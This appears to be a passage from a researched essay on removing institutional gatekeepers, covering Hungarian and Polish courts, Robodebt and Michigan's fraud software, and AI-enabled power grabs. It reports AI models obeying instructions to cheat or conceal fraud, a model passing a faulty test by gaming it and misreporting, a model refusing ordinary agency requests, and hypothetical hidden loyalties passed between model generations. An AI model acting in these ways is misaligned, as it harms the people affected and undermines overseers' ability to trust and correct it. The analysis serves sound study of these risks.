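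The Committee also objects to the plan to remove András Zs. Varga, the Kúria's president, whom Fidesz elected after changing the law to make him eligible. The amendment lets judges start a recall, and the prime minister has said that two-thirds of them would have to support it before parliament could act. Judges who signed a failed recall could expect retaliation. If 60 per cent voted against Varga, he would stay in office without his colleagues' confidence. Ukraine's experience supports these doubts. After a 2014 law removed the country's court presidents, judges voted most of them back in.

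The legal scholar Nóra Chronowski defends Sulyok's removal as a justified exception in Verfassungsblog's *The New Constitutional Amendment and the Removal of the President* (2026). She points out that the clause is limited to a transition. She also notes that in 2025 Sulyok signed, without comment, an amendment allowing the government to suspend some people's citizenship, and that he invoked constitutional principles only when his own job was at risk. Impeachment was also unlikely to succeed, because the Constitutional Court decides impeachments and Fidesz had shaped its membership.

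Some of her other arguments are weaker. She points out that Sulyok could stand again, but the parliament that removed him would choose the winner. She also cites earlier clauses that ended particular officials' terms, including András Baka's, but European courts ruled against Hungary over both removals she mentions.

The amendment meets the Venice Commission's condition of a legitimate purpose, but it falls short of the conditions on reasons and consultation. It meets the condition on successors better for the Kúria than for the Constitutional Court.

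### Why Hungary moved faster than Poland

The four Hungarian judges left less than five months after the election. In Poland, Tusk's coalition was still fighting to seat judges in vacancies that had arisen naturally almost three years after the 2023 election. Tisza did not have much more public support than Tusk's coalition. It won 54 per cent of the vote and 70 per cent of the seats, almost the same seat bonus that Fidesz received in 2022 (Sadurski 2026, *Magyar's Constitutional Moment*). The parties in Tusk's coalition also won about 54 per cent of the vote, but Poland's more proportional system gave them 54 per cent of the seats, which left them 28 seats short of the number needed to override a veto.

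The presidents' different powers widened the gap between Hungary and Poland. Hungary's president can delay a law but not block it, and parliament could remove him by amending the constitution. Poland's president can veto laws, and voters elect him separately from parliament.

Fidesz used its large majority to capture Hungary's courts by mostly lawful means, and the government that replaced it can use the same means. Law and Justice never had such a majority and broke the law to take control of Poland's Constitutional Tribunal. European courts therefore had clearer grounds to condemn the capture in Poland than in Hungary, but Polish politicians found it harder to reverse.

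In Poland, capture can last about as long as the terms of the people who protect it. Eight of the tribunal's 15 seats had become vacant by September 2026, so a cooperative president could have given it a new majority without removing anyone. President Nawrocki's term and Święczkowski's term as head of the tribunal both run until 2030, and Law and Justice could return to government before then, in the 2027 election. In the ordinary courts, a judge appointed at 40 in 2020 could serve until 2045.

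Hungary's capture ended sooner after the change of government, but the reversal may be no more secure. Under the current electoral system, another party with 54 per cent of the vote could amend the constitution again and remove the judges and officials Tisza chose.

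## What happened when software took over officials' decisions

The disputes in Poland and Hungary were about who should hold an office. Since the 2010s, governments have also handed some officials' decisions to software, usually to save money. The officials it replaced rarely had a legal veto, but they checked the facts before the government acted against someone.

### Robodebt in Australia

Australians on unemployment or student benefits report their earnings every fortnight, and their payment falls as their earnings rise. The Department of Human Services compared these reports with tax office records, as Information Age's *Crude and cruel shameful robodebt findings laid bare* explains. When the two didn't match, an officer usually got payslips or payroll records to see when the person had earned the money. The department investigated about 20,000 people a year this way.

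The scheme later known as Robodebt began as a pilot in 2015 and was largely automated the next year. The software spread a person's income evenly over the period in the tax record, often a whole year, and calculated a debt unless the person could prove the figures wrong.

In an invented example with a simplified rule, a benefit pays A$550 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100 in that fortnight. A student receives it for half the year, while she studies and earns nothing. She works full time for the other half, claims no benefit and earns A$26,000. She owes nothing. Averaging her income over all 26 fortnights makes it appear that she earned A$1,000 in each, which would have cut her benefit by A$450 a fortnight. Over the 13 fortnights she received the benefit, this produces a false debt of A$5,850.

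Anyone who looked at her payslips would have seen the mistake. Students were especially likely to have uneven earnings because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide, according to *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, an article in The Conversation by an expert who reported to the later inquiry. The scheme reviewed earnings from as far back as 2010–11, so people had to find payslips from jobs they had left years earlier. By late 2016 the department was sending about 20,000 letters a week.

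According to LSJ, an Australian law journal, the Department of Social Services warned in early 2015, before the scheme began, that the plan might need a change in the law. Scott Morrison, then the responsible minister, signed a document that mentioned this. But the proposal that went to cabinet left out the fact that the department would use averaging to determine debts.

Frontline staff could see the errors in individual files. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, wrote to the head of the Department of Human Services in early 2017 to explain what was going wrong. In March that year Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that hears benefit appeals, ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The department did not appeal, but it kept using averaging. Decisions at this level of the tribunal were unpublished and set no precedent, so each ruling helped only the person who had appealed.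 The government did not renew Carney's appointment that September, though this may have had nothing to do with his rulings.

The scheme lasted until November 2019, when the government conceded a case brought by Deanna Amato, a local government worker. The government had taken her tax refund to pay a debt it put at more than A$2,500. When officials finally checked her actual earnings, they found she owed A$1.48.

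Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude* reports that the scheme pursued more than 400,000 people for unlawful debts totalling A$1.73 billion. The government refunded the roughly A$750 million it had collected and cancelled the rest. It also agreed to pay A$112 million in compensation in 2020 and another A$475 million in 2025.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, called the scheme "neither fair nor legal". The commission heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. It found the cabinet proposal misleading. The Goulburn Post reported that the commission also rejected as untrue Morrison's evidence that officials had told him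 averaging was established practice. Morrison disputes the findings against him.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme made several recommendations that would restore some of the lost checks. Managers would consult frontline staff and respond to their feedback. Agencies would publish the rules behind automated decisions so that independent experts could examine them, and a public body would audit the systems.

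### Michigan's fraud system

Michigan's unemployment agency made a similar mistake with a more serious accusation. In October 2013 it began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to look for fraud. When a claimant's account differed from an employer's, the software sent the claimant a questionnaire. If the claimant did not answer within about ten days, or gave an answer the software classified as an admission, it recorded a finding of fraud. Many questionnaires went to online accounts that people had stopped using because they had found work. MiDAS also averaged income, spreading a quarter's pay evenly across the weeks in that quarter.

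An investigator would have asked whether the person had lied or made a mistake, since the law counts a false statement as fraud only if it is deliberate. The penalty was four times the disputed benefits, plus repayment, so a person accused of wrongly taking $1,000 owed $5,000 before interest. The state could take the money from wages and tax refunds.

Lawyers for unemployed workers, including a legal clinic at the University of Michigan, noticed that clients were arriving with the same unexplained accusations. Workers sued in federal court in April 2015, and that autumn the agency stopped making fully automated fraud findings, which it had been doing for almost two years.

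The agency then reviewed 62,784 fraud findings from this period:

| How the agency made the finding | Findings | Share that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Software with some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% |

About 44,000 accusations, 70 per cent of the total, were false. The agency did not assign cases to the two groups at random, so the difference between them cannot show exactly how many errors people prevented. But 44 per cent of the accusations that involved a person were still wrong, so involving one did not guarantee a proper check. By August 2017 the state had repaid about $21 million. In 2022 Michigan's Supreme Court allowed victims to seek damages, and the state agreed to pay another $20 million.

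### Dishonest instructions to people and machines

Australian cabinet ministers wanted savings, and officials and software produced false debts without ministers having to ask for them. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) tested whether people cheat more when they can give a machine a goal without spelling out how to reach it.

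Participants watched ten die rolls on a screen and earned from one cent for each reported one up to six cents for each reported six. Some reported the rolls themselves, while others had a simple program do it and instructed it in one of three ways. The first study had 597 participants, and a second with 801 gave almost the same results.

| How participants reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
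|---|---|
| Themselves | 95% |
| By writing a rule for each number | About 75% |
| By choosing example data to train the program | About 50% |
| By setting a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

A participant who cheated by writing rules had to tell the program to report a six when the die showed a two. Turning a dial towards profit had the same effect but was easier to excuse.

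In a further experiment, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for a human agent and for an AI model. The human agents earned a bonus for doing what the writer wanted. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior* reports that the human agents obeyed 42 per cent of the instructions to cheat as much as possible, while GPT-4 obeyed 93 per cent. In a second game, where participants could hide earnings from a 35 per cent tax that went to the Red Cross, the human agents obeyed 26 per cent of such instructions and GPT-4 obeyed 61 per cent.

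Participants who wrote the instructions asked machines to cheat no more often than they asked humans to in the die-roll game, and only slightly more often in the tax game. Machines and humans differed more in how often they refused. Köbis and colleagues also tried adding warnings to the instructions. A general reminder about honesty had little effect on most models. An explicit ban on misreporting the die rolls worked best, but only when it came at the end of the user's message, so it is of little use when the user wants to cheat.

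The human agents were online volunteers with a few cents at stake. Officials could well be more obedient, because a civil servant who refuses an order may lose a career. But officials also have professional standards and may fear prosecution, which could make them less obedient.

The AI models in the study are also old. Researchers do not appear to have repeated the experiments on the newest ones, but two papers from 2026 deal with related behaviour. *I must delete the evidence* (2026) describes a simulation in which 16 models worked for a company with instructions to protect its profits, even if that meant covering up fraud and violence. Twelve followed the criminal instructions at least half the time, and seven always did. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was among the four that resisted, although it had obeyed 98 per cent of the instructions to cheat at dice. Whether a model obeys instructions to tell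 small lies is therefore a poor predictor of what it will do when the harm is obvious.

*Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) tested newer models on programming tasks that they could not complete honestly because one of the tests was wrong. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated in 240 attempts, and reported the faulty test in 238 of them. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 103 of 120 attempts by writing code to satisfy the faulty test, and clearly explained the problem to the user in only 19 of those. But the same model never chose the shortcut in 200 written dilemmas. Nobody had told these models to cheat, so the results do not measure obedience, but they show that a government could not judge a model's honesty by asking it what it would do.

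### How much the US government uses AI

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) publishes a yearly inventory of AI uses in federal agencies. The latest edition, which covers 2025 and came out in April 2026, lists 3,611 uses. Agencies had deployed or were piloting 1,818 of them, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026).

According to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), the number of AI uses disclosed by federal agencies rose by 69 per cent in a year. Some of the increase comes from better reporting. According to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, NASA's count rose from 18 to 425, mainly because it began to include research projects. Without NASA, the increase was about 51 per cent. The figures exclude the Defense Department and parts of the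 intelligence community.

Agencies classed 445 uses, or 12.3 per cent, as "high-impact", meaning that the AI's output is the principal basis for a decision or action with serious effects on people's rights or safety. The Washington Examiner's *Trump promised to drain the swamp. AI is making it unfireable* reports that the Department of Veterans Affairs had the most, with 215, followed by the Justice Department with 114 and Homeland Security with 55. The category is only a rough guide to how much AI decides about individuals, because it includes safety systems and projects not yet in use, and excludes software that strongly influences an official's decision without being its main basis.

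The Biden administration had used a broader test, covering AI that "significantly influenced" an outcome. Brookings found 32 uses that agencies had moved out of the riskier category by 2025, including nine in law enforcement at the Justice Department. One helps FBI field offices decide which threats to look at first. For more than half of the 32, the agency's reason was that AI was not the principal basis for a decision. Michigan could have said the same about many of its findings with some human involvement, and 44 per cent of those were wrong. In August 2026 the government's personnel office advised that AI used to help evaluate job applicants probably isn't high-impact either, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026).

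The high-impact label requires an agency to test the system, monitor it and let people appeal. Agencies left out some of the required information about safeguards for more than 85 per cent of the high-impact uses already deployed. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, a register built from the same data, lists only 16 with an appeal process. Some agencies may have safeguards they did not report, but a person who wants to challenge a decision would have trouble finding out about them.

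Many of the uses do not replace anyone's judgment. The border agency has an AI translator for when no human interpreter is available. Schneier on Security's *AI Use by the US Government Is Ballooning* (2026) argues that an officer with a competent AI translator is better than one who cannot communicate.

### Approval without judgment

An agency can also keep the official but leave them little to decide. Niu (2026), in *The Chancellor Trap*, compares AI systems that select documents and draft recommendations to the ministers who controlled what Chinese emperors read. The emperors still approved each decision, but checking the facts behind it took far more effort than accepting the draft.

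In *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026), Sania, Ziosi and Barez compared six surveillance and policing systems, from American number-plate readers to China's platform for monitoring Xinjiang. They found that human oversight had little effect where users did not follow the rules for it. One of the six is Lavender, which the Israeli army used in Gaza to identify suspected militants. Intelligence officers told +972 Magazine in 2024 that they spent about 20 seconds on each suggested target before approving it. The army replied that its analysts examine targets independently.

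Failures of this kind may be hard to see from outside. Niu found that countries with more digitised governments had fewer publicly recorded AI failures between 2016 and 2024, after allowing for the growth of their AI industries. These governments may deal with errors internally before the public hears of them, or they may make fewer errors, and the data cannot show which.

### Saving money and removing a veto

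Australia and Michigan automated these decisions to recover money with fewer staff, not to get rid of officials who were refusing political orders. The false accusations were a costly failure even for the governments, and both stopped and paid people back, though only after years of complaints and lawsuits. A president who wants to convict a newspaper editor would count a false conviction as a success, so complaints about errors would not persuade the president to stop.

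But removing the official has some of the same effects whatever the motive. Before Robodebt, an officer who doubted a debt could hold the file and phone the employer. Taylor could only write to her superiors, because the letters went out without her. The software also let the department send as many letters in a week as officers had once handled in a year.

Some AI tools in the federal inventory are closer to political control. The Administration for Children and Families, which funds programmes such as early education for poor children, has two that check grants and job descriptions for conflicts with President Trump's orders against diversity programmes. An official doing this by hand could read the orders narrowly, or take a month over each file. FedScoop reports that Eric Ueland, a senior OMB official, has suggested using AI more widely to keep agencies' work "consistent with presidential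 direction and presidential intent". An elected president is entitled to have lawful orders carried out, and the tools may only flag files for staff to review. But if staff accept whatever the tools flag, the president no longer depends on them to agree with the tools' reading of the orders.

Automation also makes some wrongs easier to undo. Robodebt applied one rule to everyone, so once the government conceded the rule was unlawful, it could search its records for every debt based on averaging and refund the money. Poland has no comparable way to find the wrong decisions made by its 2,700 disputed judges, because each case rests on its own evidence and one judge's reasoning.

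## What the precedents predict if AI can do the gatekeepers' work

Australia and Michigan automated a fairly simple task, comparing people's reported earnings with other records. More capable AI could also read case files, draft charges and rule on claims. A ruler who wants obedient prosecutors or judges could then use software instead of having to find people who would obey, as earlier rulers did.

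### The five limits on replacing people

Rulers who replaced officials had to find enough replacements who could do the job, and they also faced delays, publicity and the risk that the replacements would refuse too. For desk work, AI would largely remove the shortage of replacements. Rozenshtein (2025), in *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, reports that a Pentagon system for analysing video lets 20 people do work that once took 2,000. A government with a working model for asylum decisions could run as many copies as its computers allowed. It would still need people to make arrests and guard prisons, at least until robots could do so.

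AI would also weaken the trade-off between loyalty and competence. Unlike Egorov and Sonin's able vizier, software with nothing to gain from betrayal could be skilled without being disloyal, but it would still have to do the job well. In a pilot by the Home Office, the British ministry in charge of immigration, 9 per cent of AI summaries of asylum interviews were too inaccurate or incomplete to keep, according to Computing's *Home Office AI tool for asylum decisions under fire*. The tool used a model based on GPT-4, and newer models would probably make fewer mistakes.

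Poland's Law and Justice party ran out of time to replace the judges it inherited. A government that used an AI model in every office could change the model's instructions within days. Because software has no tenure, a new government could also undo this kind of capture much faster than Poland has undone the capture of its courts. That would give the old ruler more reason to avoid losing an election.

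Publicity would limit rulers less. In Lawfare, the legal scholars Cullen O'Keefe, Alan Rozenshtein and Christoph Winter expect government AI systems to protect secrets by default, so officials may give them the most controversial work. Online actions, such as hacking a rival politician, may also be hard to trace to the government. But thousands of dismissals would still attract attention, and so would wrong decisions, as they did in Michigan. If investigators could get the computer logs, these could be a better record than a witness's memory.

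AI could almost eliminate the risk that gatekeepers start refusing again, because a model that obeys will normally keep obeying until somebody changes it. In the die-roll experiments by Köbis and colleagues, GPT-4 already followed instructions to cheat far more often than people did. The main exception would be a system whose developer designed it to refuse.

Two further obstacles would remain. One is legal authority, because laws and constitutions give many decisions to a particular kind of person. India's Supreme Court published draft rules in June 2026 that would bar AI from deciding cases, bail or the credibility of witnesses (Outlook India, *Supreme Court's AI Rules Explained*). In *The Inevitable Presidential AI Model*, DiNapoli (2026) asks whether AI agents that replaced US cabinet members would count as "Officers of the United States", who need Senate confirmation. Justice Department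 lawyers have long held that a president cannot delegate some decisions, such as whether to sign a bill.

The other obstacle is public acceptance. Tom Davidson, a researcher on AI risks, argues in Filan's podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* that even a ruler with an army of robots would want people to see the government as legitimate. A conviction by a human judge is more useful to such a ruler than one issued by an AI, which is a reason to keep the judge.

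### Open and hidden loyalty

Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar make the most alarming version of the argument in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Even dictators depend on soldiers, officials and workers, but the paper argues that AI that outperforms human experts could end this dependence and let a small group, or one person, seize power even in an established democracy.

The simplest way around human gatekeepers is an AI workforce that openly obeys one leader. In one scenario, a popular president orders AI systems throughout the executive branch to put presidential directives first, with only minimal checks on legality. Officials resign in protest, AI systems take over their work and the courts allow it. A leader may not need to demand that the systems obey illegal orders. Developers could train a military system to follow both the law and the head of state without settling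 which comes first, and that omission would matter only in a crisis.

An AI system could also have a hidden loyalty. For example, the head of an AI company could have its models train their successors to serve that person secretly, and each generation could pass the loyalty on until the government bought one of the models. Forethought judged in 2025 that this would be very hard to do unnoticed, because it would take many people a lot of technical work. It would become easier if AI did the work. In the terms used for courts, this would be capture by the supplier, and the ruler might not know about it either.

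A third danger is exclusive access to the most capable systems, which could help a leader find legal loopholes, plan a campaign against opponents or break into military computers. All three dangers depend on AI well beyond what existed in 2025, and the first two also depend on governments and armies using it widely. The history of captured courts supports the claim that leaders seek loyal subordinates, but it provides much less evidence about whether a company could hide an AI system's loyalties from its own engineers and outside auditors.

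### Rozenshtein's five mechanisms

Rozenshtein, a law professor and former Justice Department lawyer, argues that presidents could gain a great deal of power from much less advanced AI. He describes five mechanisms:

- AI-assisted attacks on power grids or banks could give presidents a constant reason to use emergency powers.
- Automated surveillance could let the government punish every violation of a law, where prosecutors now have to choose.
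- The government could flood the public with messages tailored to each person.
- Secrecy about national security could hide systems that are already hard to understand, and those systems could act before Congress or a court knew about it.
- A model trained on the president's speeches, orders and posts could apply the president's preferences to decisions throughout the government.

The first four mechanisms extend what a president can do, and the fifth gives the president more control over the people who carry it out. Rozenshtein quotes Harry Truman's prediction that Dwight Eisenhower would give orders as president "and nothing will happen". With nearly 3 million employees, much of the government was beyond any president's practical control. Under the fifth mechanism, officials might have to clear each decision with the model, even on subjects the president had never considered.

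This fits the history of purges better than the other four do. Trump's administration fired immigration judges and frightened the rest, but it still had to wait for thousands of separate decisions. Rozenshtein, talking with the law professor Goldsmith in *Executive Power in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, says that a model that scores every asylum application would be easy to build, and that each president could set it to be as strict or generous as they liked.

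Goldsmith doubts that a model could learn preferences that keep changing, and cites a second American strike on a boat in September 2025, which Trump later said he would not have wanted. Rozenshtein answers that the model only has to predict the president's wishes better than a distant official does, and that it would matter most in obscure decisions that no political appointee has time to follow. That is a good answer for wetland permits, but a ruler who wants to jail an editor already follows the case closely, and so gains from the model's obedience and hardly at all from its knowledge of his wishes.

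DiNapoli, an Army lawyer, expects the larger change in the Oval Office, where a single model would gather information from every agency and advise the president. Officials would still be free to refuse, so this threatens gatekeepers less than Rozenshtein's version, but the president could come to depend heavily on one source of advice.

AI's speed is a separate problem. A court can often stop an unlawful policy while officials are still carrying it out, as the EU's Court of Justice did when Poland forced out its older Supreme Court judges. Three scholars writing in Lawfare warn that AI could fully carry out such a policy before a judge can act. The victims could then only seek compensation.

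### Fifty people and one model

A calculation shows why copies of one model differ from a staff of people. Suppose an unlawful order needs the cooperation of 50 people, from the lawyer who drafts it to the officer who carries it out. If each has a 5 per cent chance of refusing, whatever the others do, and one refusal stops the order, it has about an 8 per cent chance (0.95^50) of going through.

The ruler then replaces 40 of them with copies of one model. Because the copies have the same training, they all obey or all refuse, again with a 0.05 probability of refusal. The order now depends on 11 independent decisions, the model's and those of the ten remaining people, so it goes through with a probability of 0.95^11, or about 57 per cent. The order is more likely to go through than before, even though the model is no more obedient than the people it replaced.

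| Who carries out the order | Chance it goes through | Chance if the ruler can replace each refuser once | People who refuse at first, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 people | 8% | 88% | 2.5 |
| 10 people and one model | 57% | 97% | 0.5 |
| One model | 95% | Over 99% | 0 |

In the third column, a successor also refuses with probability 0.05, so a post blocks the order only if two holders in a row refuse (0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025). The same applies to a second model. A ruler who can replace refusers quickly gains much less from AI, because the order would probably go through anyway. But the ruler would still save time and face fewer witnesses. Among 50 people, two or three would typically refuse, and any of them could talk to a reporter.

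The results also depend on people deciding independently. Suppose instead that every person, and the model, obeys nine orders out of ten, but the tenth is so shocking that each has an even chance of refusing it. The average refusal rate is still 5 per cent, but about 90 per cent of orders go through with either workforce, and both almost always stop the shocking one. Real officials probably fall between these two cases, since they talk to one another and recognise some of the same abuses.

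The model's refusal rate matters even more. If the model refused unlawful orders 90 per cent of the time, the mixed workforce would let about 6 per cent through, slightly less than the 50 people would. If the model never refused, the workforce would let 60 per cent through.

The calculation also assumes that the order needs everyone's cooperation, which may not be true of an order to seize power by force. Davidson suggests that a coup could succeed with a loyal tenth of the armed forces if the rest did nothing, so a ruler might need to automate only a small part of an army.

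### Predictions from the earlier methods

If governments use AI as they have used other ways around gatekeepers, each of those ways suggests a prediction. The last column gives an observation that would count against that prediction.

| Earlier method | Prediction | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Trials without juries | AI adjudicators arrive as a temporary answer to a backlog, and governments keep renewing them | Human hearings return when the backlog clears |
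| Special tribunals | AI first decides the cases of unpopular groups, such as migrants or alleged gang members | Governments start with cases that affect most voters |
| Emergency decrees | Governments introduce AI under emergency powers and keep it afterwards | Legislatures approve the systems first, or use ends with the emergency |
| Acting officials | Agencies run important systems as long "pilots" to avoid approval | Pilots end on time or go to the legislature for a vote |
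| Court-packing | Judges keep their seats, but the government controls the software that sorts files and drafts rulings | Courts choose and control their own software |
| Early retirement | Software takes over the work of officials who retire, and their posts disappear | Agencies that use AI still fill their vacancies |
| Purges | Governments dismiss more people because they can spare their skills, and keep some human posts as formalities | Agencies that use AI dismiss no more people, and those who remain often overrule it |

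The United Kingdom offers an early, partial test of the first prediction, though the replacements are people. The Immigration and Asylum Bill would replace the tribunal that hears immigration appeals with a new authority. Trained adjudicators, "much like magistrates", would replace judges, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Judges in Britain to be replaced in asylum appeals* (2026). Ministers cite the backlog as the reason. It stood at 151,767 cases in March 2026, with an average wait of 61 weeks, according to Westminster Brief's *Immigration and Asylum*.

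The authority would also decide on immigration bail and on challenges to the loss of citizenship (Bell, 2026, *The Immigration and Asylum Bill (Part 1)*). It would sit within the Home Office and review that department's decisions, although ministers promise that it will be independent and that further review will be possible (Johnson, 2026, *Immigration*). The bill supports the part of the prediction about backlogs but counts against the part about temporary measures, because ministers are proposing a permanent change from the start.

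Eastern Eye's *Experts raise concerns over AI use in immigration tribunals* reports that immigration judges already have approval to use a restricted version of Microsoft's Copilot to prepare hearings and write decisions. The Home Office plans to use its own AI summaries on cases that may later reach those judges. If similar models summarise the evidence at both stages, the same mistake could get through both, as in the calculation with 40 copies. India's courts also have an enormous backlog, but the country's draft rules take the opposite approach.

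The prediction about acting officials is harder to test, because agencies have good reasons to try out software before using it widely. *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* (O'Keefe, 2026) proposes a remedy modelled on Senate confirmation. Congress would ban AI from some sensitive work, such as criminal investigations and prosecutions, unless it had approved the particular system by law. Agencies could test systems without approval, and O'Keefe recognises that the law would have to define testing carefully to prevent abuse. The president could veto the ban, so Congress would probably have to pass it under a president who wanted it.

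Human posts can become formalities without anyone planning it. According to Niu, officials in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal could in theory review the file of a parent whom software had labelled a high fraud risk, but in practice they could hardly overcome the label. The rate at which officials overrule software is an imperfect measure of whether they really review its work, since they should rarely overrule good software. An auditor could learn more by adding some deliberately wrong drafts to the software's output and counting how many the officials catch.

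### Slow adoption

Governments buy and use software slowly. Goldsmith is "very skeptical" that the US government could build anything like Rozenshtein's system within three to five years. Rozenshtein concedes that enthusiasts tend to forget such obstacles, but replies that because the presidency is already so strong, even a 10 per cent increase in its power would matter.

Slow adoption makes a sudden takeover of the whole government less likely, but it gives less protection to people whose cases are easy to automate. Asylum claims, benefit decisions and tax assessments arrive in large numbers and in similar formats, and the officials who decide them tend to have weaker tenure than judges. Adoption could also speed up in an emergency such as a war or pandemic, when Forethought expects leaders to face less scrutiny.

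### The chancellor trap

Another objection is that a ruler who replaces officials with AI may end up depending on the AI. Niu calls this the chancellor trap and describes three ways Chinese emperors lost power to the people who served them.

In the Qin dynasty, the chancellor Zhao Gao brought a deer to court and called it a horse. Some officials agreed, and he later had those who called it a deer prosecuted. After that, nobody dared tell the emperor anything the chancellor disliked. Niu compares this to AI models that learn to agree with their users because people rate agreement highly in training. A ruler who wanted only obedience could get a flattering AI adviser that hid bad news.

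Tang emperors used palace eunuchs to carry urgent military orders past a slow bureaucracy. The eunuchs came to control which reports the emperor saw first, much as a search system now determines which documents an official reads.

The Ming case is the closest precedent for removing gatekeepers. In 1380 the Hongwu Emperor abolished the post of prime minister to rule alone. But no emperor could answer every report, so secretaries began attaching a proposed reply to each one. The emperors usually accepted these drafts, and the secretaries gained much of the prime minister's former power.

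*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) adds that authoritarian states control people by threatening to punish them, which does not work on AI. It also predicts that automation will leave these states with many unemployed and discontented citizens. A ruler could still retrain or switch off a disobedient system, so the first point matters mainly if AI becomes hard to control. Davidson accepts that this could happen. A ruler might seize power with AI that only seemed loyal and later lose power to it.

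The trap gives rulers good reason to be cautious, but it does little to protect citizens. The Ming secretaries gained influence over the emperor without becoming a safeguard for his subjects. An AI system that quietly shaped a president's choices might still help jail an editor. Rulers have also delegated for centuries despite knowing the danger, because the work was too much for one person.

### The gains from reliable administration

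Goldsmith raises the strongest objection when he asks why Rozenshtein compares the change to dictatorship. If voters choose the president and the AI obeys the law, it isn't obvious that officials who quietly ignore lawful orders would do better. Rozenshtein himself expects AI to make government faster, more accurate and less biased. Two people with the same claim could get the same answer, whereas an asylum seeker's chances now depend heavily on which judge hears the case.

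Goldsmith's argument depends on the AI obeying the law. Rozenshtein points out that nobody is sure how to build such a system or whether Congress would require it. O'Keefe, who supports the idea, warns that clever systems could exploit gaps in the law without breaking it. Strict obedience can also lead to more punishment than Congress intended, because Congress set some harsh penalties on the assumption that prosecutors would ignore minor violations. A government could also search its opponents' records for violations and leave its allies alone.

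The gains are therefore easiest to secure where the rules are clear and outsiders can check the results. The Robodebt commission's proposal to publish the rules behind the software would let outsiders check benefit decisions. A decision to prosecute an editor is much harder to check this way, because the law may permit the charge and the editor's best protection may be a prosecutor who thinks bringing it would be wrong.

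## Whether an AI system or its maker can refuse

A government that gives a prosecutor's work to an AI model no longer needs the prosecutor's consent, but others may still be able to refuse. Developers train models to decline some requests, the company that sells a model sets terms for its use, and someone has to approve the system before an agency can deploy it.

AI models already refuse government users, though not always for good reasons. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, refused some requests from staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), nothing suggests that anyone meant to obstruct the agency, and Anthropic helped fix the problem.

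### Anthropic and the Department of Defense

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Department of Defense prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which machines attack people without a human decision. These limits were only contractual, because Anthropic could not see what the department asked Claude to do, and could not alter or shut down a model once the department had it.

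In autumn 2025 the department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every AI services contract. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would label the company a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act, a law for directing private industry in the national interest, to make it supply Claude without the restrictions.

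Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. In early March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws.

Amodei accepted that the department makes military decisions, and offered to help it move to another supplier. But he argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

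Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. His under secretary, Emil Michael, said the company had offered to consider exceptions if the department called it in real time. The worry was reasonable, because a commander in the middle of an operation can hardly wait for a supplier to consider an exception. Michael also feared that Anthropic would change how Claude behaved, and complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a military operation. Amodei had told the department that Anthropic did not object to that use.

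### Two courts and two laws

Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court. On 26 March, Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, temporarily blocked the president's ban, Hegseth's order to contractors and one of the designations (*Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, 2026). She did not decide who should set limits on military AI, and noted that everyone agreed the department could stop using Claude. But the government had gone much further, and the president's order would have barred even the National Endowment for the Arts from using Claude to design its website.

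On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had punished the company for criticising it in public. In his memo justifying the designation, Michael complained of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Yet the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael wrote to Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

The other designation rests on a 2018 procurement law. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington that hears challenges to the designation, upheld it by two votes to one on 25 September. The law covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product so that it fails to work. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the majority counted Anthropic's training of new versions of Claude as manipulation, even if its intentions were noble. Judge Karen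 Henderson, dissenting, pointed out that the law lists "manipulate" alongside words such as "sabotage", and argued that it was never meant to cover a contractor's open and honest restrictions.

Both rulings on the designations could be right because the two laws define the risk differently. The courts disagree more directly about free speech. The D.C. Circuit held that the department excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views. Hegseth's ultimatum supports that holding, since he tied the threat to that term. The memo's complaint about the press supports Lin's opposing view.

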